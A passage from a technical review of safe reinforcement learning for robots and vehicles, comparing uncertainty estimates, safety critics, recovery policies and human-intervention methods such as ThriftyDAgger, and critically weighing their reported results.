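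Wendl and colleagues say the 25,000 steps amount to roughly ten minutes of driving. They collected these steps with the policy they had trained in the simulator, so training that started from the recorded data still depended indirectly on the simulator. Vignola and colleagues collected their data with a safe but mediocre policy and then trained for 75 episodes. They also ran a version of SBSRL that used only the average of its five networks' cost predictions, and it had higher costs during training than the full version. This suggests that checking each network separately made the real car safer, but three runs are too few to show how reliable the effect is.

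In these tests, the car could touch a tyre and still count as safe. Vignola and colleagues set the cost limit at 15 to allow minor contact. Both studies also report costs averaged over the random seeds, so an average below the limit could hide a single hard collision. The neural-network versions that ran on the car also do not meet the theorems' conditions, as Vignola and colleagues state for SBSRL.

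The hardware tests do not show which method is better, because they used different starting policies and data. Vignola and colleagues compared the two in simulation, with 25 runs on each of five tasks, and report that SBSRL stayed within the limit while earning more reward. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote the SafeOpt, ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

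Both methods also learn in separate episodes, and the car has to return to a starting position after each one. On a test track, a person can move it back. A car learning in traffic would have to get itself out of every situation it explored. Both groups list learning without resets as an open problem.

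## Stopping exploration when uncertainty is high

ActSafe and SBSRL approve a whole policy before an episode begins, while SOOPER also checks each action during the episode. Many other methods rely only on checking each action. These methods usually have no safety guarantee, but they don't require the developer to start with a policy that is safe under every plausible model.

### Slowing down near unfamiliar obstacles

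A robot can learn about collisions without damaging itself if it only has slow ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents a planner that compares many possible paths before each move. An ensemble of networks, each run with dropout, uses a camera image to predict the probability of a collision on each path. The planner increases this probability when the predictions disagree, then multiplies it by the square of the robot's speed.

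Suppose the networks' average score for a path is −3, which corresponds to a 5% collision probability, and the standard deviation of the scores is 2. Adding one standard deviation raises the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. A car that would have driven at 1.2 metres per second then has to slow down to 0.5 to keep the expected collision cost the same. As the car collects data and the networks' scores get closer together, it can speed up again.

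Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate was useful or only made the robot slower everywhere. They replaced the estimate with a constant in a simulation of a small drone and one obstacle. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made it safer only by making the drone fly much too slowly. With the uncertainty estimate, the drone collided at lower speeds and still made good progress, so the estimate contained information about where caution was needed.

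The results on real robots were weaker. A drone had substantially fewer collisions over five training runs but took longer to approach its target speed. A remote-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a car that ignored uncertainty, and drove about as well. Kahn and colleagues trained each version of the car only twice, for about 15 minutes each time, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

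In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), Lütjens, Everett and How extended the method to simulated moving pedestrians. Their vehicle steers away from directions in which its collision predictions are uncertain. They did not multiply the uncertainty by speed, because slowing down can be dangerous on a highway. Five networks, each run twenty times with dropout, gave the vehicle 100 predictions in 32 milliseconds.

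The vehicle was trained with accurate sensor data and then tested with four kinds of faulty data. Average uncertainty rose from 0.36 in training conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41. The vehicle had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty when the data were noisy or when the pedestrian's position or speed was missing. When observations dropped out at random, the two vehicles had about the same number of collisions, although uncertainty was more than five times its normal level. Detecting high uncertainty therefore helps only if the vehicle has a safer action to choose.

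The method also failed to flag the case that had motivated it. Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle among pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, then tested it among pedestrians who do not, and uncertainty hardly rose. They suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the test observations were not new to the network, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away.

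### SEVI: a critic, two thresholds and a recovery policy

A robot arm about to jam a connector may need to back out, not just slow down. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a system that checks every action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe or unfamiliar ones. A separate recovery policy then moves the robot away from danger until the ordinary task policy proposes an acceptable action.

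The check uses a safety critic, a network that predicts the risk of a future safety violation. Its training target resembles the one for Q-values:

risk now = c + (1 − c) × 0.99 × risk at the next step

Here c is 1 if a violation occurs at this step and 0 otherwise. If an action is certain to cause a violation in twenty steps, its risk is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The critic is an evidential network, so it also estimates its epistemic uncertainty about the risk in the same pass. SEVI trains two such critics and uses the higher of their two risk estimates and the higher of their two uncertainty estimates.

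For inserting a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with a risk of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 goes ahead. If its uncertainty were 0.6, the recovery policy would take over, even though the predicted risk is low. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs and kept them fixed. The risk threshold is quite permissive, because an action with an even chance of an immediate violation has a risk of 0.5, which is below the threshold.

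People recorded 200 demonstrations for the recovery policy by steering the arm from near-failures back to safety. Training on these recordings avoids experiments near failure, where a wrong move could break something. The policy learns to reduce the predicted risk while staying close to what the people did. However, high uncertainty can also trigger recovery in situations unlike the demonstrations, where the recovery policy may be as unreliable as the task policy.

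In the USB task, a real robot arm had to pick up the connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a computer's motherboard. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy 50 times. The table gives averages over the three sessions.

| Method | Unsafe events in three hours | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
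| SERL, no safety check | 56 | 71% |
| SAC, no safety check | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| SQRL-style risk check and recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 15 | 83% |

On the real robot, SEVI had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style method, which used the same recovery policy but no uncertainty estimate. In two simulated tasks, the reductions were 30.0% for pulling a block out of a stack and 13.4% for placing a nut on a peg. The real-robot counts varied by only three or four between sessions, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single task in one laboratory. Even with SEVI, the robot had an unsafe event about every twelve minutes.

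Most of the improvement came from adding the uncertainty threshold, because SEVI with the risk threshold alone was hardly better than the SQRL-style method. The uncertainty threshold was not enough by itself either, because it lets through actions that the critic predicts with low uncertainty to be dangerous. Over the three tasks, the average counts total 479 unsafe events with both thresholds and 626 with the risk threshold alone. Shithil and Liu report 31.1% fewer events with both thresholds than with the uncertainty threshold alone, which implies about 695 events without the risk threshold.

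A second threshold can also reduce unsafe events simply by stopping the robot more often. Kahn and colleagues tested for this with their constant penalty. Shithil and Liu do not report an equivalent test, which would use the risk threshold alone and lower it until the robot intervened as often as with both thresholds.

They did test whether the critic's uncertainty falls as it gets more data, which evidential networks do not always ensure. They recorded 200 failures in which the arm got stuck between two ports on the motherboard, trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, and measured the uncertainty on 50 other failures from the same place. Averaged over three critics for each training set size, uncertainty fell with each increase in data. This is good evidence that the estimate reflects a lack of data, at least in this place. Lower uncertainty does not mean that the robot should go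 there, because with enough recorded failures the risk threshold should block the action instead.

When the researchers rearranged the cables and added unfamiliar objects, the share of unsafe runs that the critic flagged fell from 82% to 57%. An ensemble flagged 43% in the changed conditions. The critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2, but this difference hardly matters for a robot that acts every 100 milliseconds. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee against violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

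### Asking a person for help

When a robot has no suitable recovery policy, a person can take over. The person's actions also show the robot what to do in that situation, so the flagged state becomes a new training example. Most work on requesting human help uses imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy a person's actions and needs no reward. A common method, DAgger, lets the robot act, records what an expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retrains it on the growing dataset.

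*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only if its proposed action is close to the expert's and the networks in its ensemble agree on that action. The second condition matters because the robot can choose nearly the same action as the expert by chance in an unfamiliar state. Menda and colleagues assume that experts stay away from danger, so a state that rarely appears in the expert's data is more likely to be close to a failure.

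*EnsembleDAgger* reports that its method was safer and learned better in simulation than earlier versions of DAgger. But as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert has to supply an action at every time step. This is exhausting for a person, though easy for a computer program.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021), a robot asks a human supervisor for help only in novel or risky states. Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, and risk is the estimated chance of not completing the task. The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask, such as in 1% of time steps, and the method sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the values that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. The robot takes back control once its actions resemble the supervisor's and its risk is below the median.

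The risk test covers familiar but difficult moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg. Hoque and colleagues tested the method on this task in simulation, starting from 30 demonstrations. The table shows how much help the robot needed in each successful training episode, and how many of 100 later attempts it completed alone.

| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help |
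|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person decides when to step in) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger interrupt a person for help when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the person's. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than either, but each interruption lasted much longer. Whether this saves effort depends on how tiring it is to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues calculate the person's workload as the number of human actions plus a fixed amount for each interruption. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work than LazyDAgger only if each interruption counts for at least about 52 actions.

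The extra human actions probably explain some of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate, because they gave the robot more examples to copy. They don't explain all of it, since the version without the novelty test received 35.1 human actions per episode, far more than HG-DAgger, and still succeeded less often.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. LazyDAgger needed 10.0 interventions for 5.1 tasks, and SafeDAgger needed 22.1 for 3.0. The players also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger. On a real surgical robot that wound a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger needed 1.42 interventions per training episode and later succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts. HG-DAgger needed 1.55 and succeeded in 10 of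 15, a difference too small to favour either method.

A budget makes the workload predictable, but the robot may keep asking for help after it has learned the task, because 1% of its states will always have the highest scores. Fixed thresholds can also lead to unnecessary requests. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that, in a driving simulator, the agent's uncertainty was high in a bend it could already handle, but stayed low when the car in front suddenly turned and the human supervisor wanted to step in.

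Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, uses earlier human interventions to learn when the agent should ask for help. It trains a network to output −1 for the actions the person took and +1 for the actions the agent would have taken instead, if they clearly differ from the person's. The agent asks for help when the output for its next action is high. As the agent learns to act like the person, the outputs fall and it asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the amount of human control needed and in learning efficiency.

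AIM's weakness is that it has no separate measure of unfamiliarity. Kahn and colleagues had warned that a network trained to predict danger may wrongly classify a completely new situation as safe. AIM also learns to predict mistakes a few steps ahead, but these predictions also depend on how well the network generalises from the situations people have shown it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that ThriftyDAgger's requests are only as good as its estimates of novelty and risk.

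The person's help can also be wrong, so when a person steps in at a flagged state, the resulting training example may have a poor label. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as guidance the robot can depart from.

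### When caution prevents learning

Kahn and colleagues warned that a robot with overly pessimistic estimates would be "perpetually scared". Like the pessimistic agent at the junction, a robot that avoids every uncertain state never collects the data that would show whether those states are safe.

Slow collisions and human demonstrations both supply some of the missing data. Lütjens and colleagues used a third method. They rewarded uncertainty at first and penalised it later, steadily changing its weight from −50,000 to 200 during training. In a test with an obstacle directly ahead, a constant penalty left the vehicle stuck with a policy that collided in 80% of runs. The changing weight led it to try other directions and find a better policy. But this method makes the agent seek out uncertain actions when it knows least, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

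*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that keeps the agent cautious from the start but relaxes the limits as the agent learns. Dyna-SAuR trains an ensemble model to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. It then trains a safety filter on episodes simulated by this model, so the filter's mistakes during training do no harm. The filter learns to avoid both failures and situations where the model is too uncertain.

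The filter changes the agent's action as little as possible. Suppose an agent pushes a cart with a force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and the filter requires a force of at least 0.5 to keep the cart safe. The filter would raise a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5 but leave 0.8 unchanged. During training, a small penalty for strictness helps keep the filter from ruling out more actions than necessary.

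The agent can still collect data up to the edge of the region where the model is reliable. After each round, Dyna-SAuR retrains the model on the new data, which extends this region, and then trains a less restrictive filter. In a task where a cart must balance a pole while moving to a distant goal, the starting data did not come close to the goal, but the agent learned to reach it with at most one failure in each of ten training runs. The three methods that Eisele and colleagues compared with Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times as many failures.

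Dyna-SAuR also had at least 100 times fewer failures with a simulated walking robot whose state is described by 17 numbers. However, the reliable region grew less in this task, and the robot's performance stopped improving. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as a standard safe learning method and less than an agent with no safety mechanism. Eisele and colleagues suggest having the agent actively seek informative data, as ActSafe does inside its safe set.

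Over-caution can also come from the safety critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure for actions the agent would choose, compared with actions in its data. This discourages untested actions, but it can make nearly every action look dangerous. If the critic gives every steering angle a risk of about 0.9, the agent cannot use those estimates to choose a direction.

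*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much the critic overestimates cost according to its uncertainty u. The weight on the overestimation is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. Before any doubling, the weight is about 0.1 for an uncertainty of 0.1 and 3.0 for an uncertainty of 20. In a simulated driving task, the error in how predicted cost changed from place to place was 0.10 for this critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

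The table shows the average reward and cost per episode in five of their six simulated tasks.

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach a goal | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car, press buttons | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car, press buttons, more hazards | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
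| Robot arm | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running robot | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic led to the highest reward in four of these tasks, so it did reduce over-caution. The evidence that it improved safety is weaker. The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer violations matches the result on the first button task when the new critic is compared with an agent that has no safety critic. Both older critics had slightly lower costs than the new one on that task.

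Bethell and colleagues also reduce uncertainty without collecting new data. They take the most uncertain examples in the replay buffer and train the critic towards costs interpolated from similar examples with low uncertainty. Leaving out this step raised costs in every task, for example from 6.32 to 8.02 in the harder button task. But if a rare, narrow hazard lies between two safe places, interpolation could train the critic to treat the hazard as safe too.

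*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns from the actions it has taken, rather than blocking any actions. At each update, SHAPO finds a small change to the weights that would make the policy perform worse. It works out how to improve this worse policy, then applies that improvement to the original. The researchers show that this resembles improving the policy under a pessimistic guess about its uncertain weights.

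The effect is largest for rare actions. In the paper's simplified example, the policy draws actions from a bell curve, and an ordinary update is proportional to the action's distance from the policy's usual choice. For an action three standard deviations away, the paper's formula makes the update about 30% larger if the action turns out badly and 24% smaller if it turns out well. The agent can still enter unfamiliar states, but it learns more from rare mistakes than from rare successes, which could slow the discovery of a good but unusual action.

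Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing safe learning methods and tested them on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It improved safety, reward or both in every task, and reduced the safety cost of the worst episodes. With a walking robot, however, the 95th percentile of safety cost stayed near one fall, so roughly one episode in twenty or more still ended in a fall.

SHAPO's caution does not depend on a direct measure of how much data the agent has. The researchers usually kept the size of the harmful change fixed during training. They calculate that this makes the agent more pessimistic as it gathers data, even though its epistemic uncertainty should fall. A version that shrank the change as data accumulated also outperformed the original learning method.
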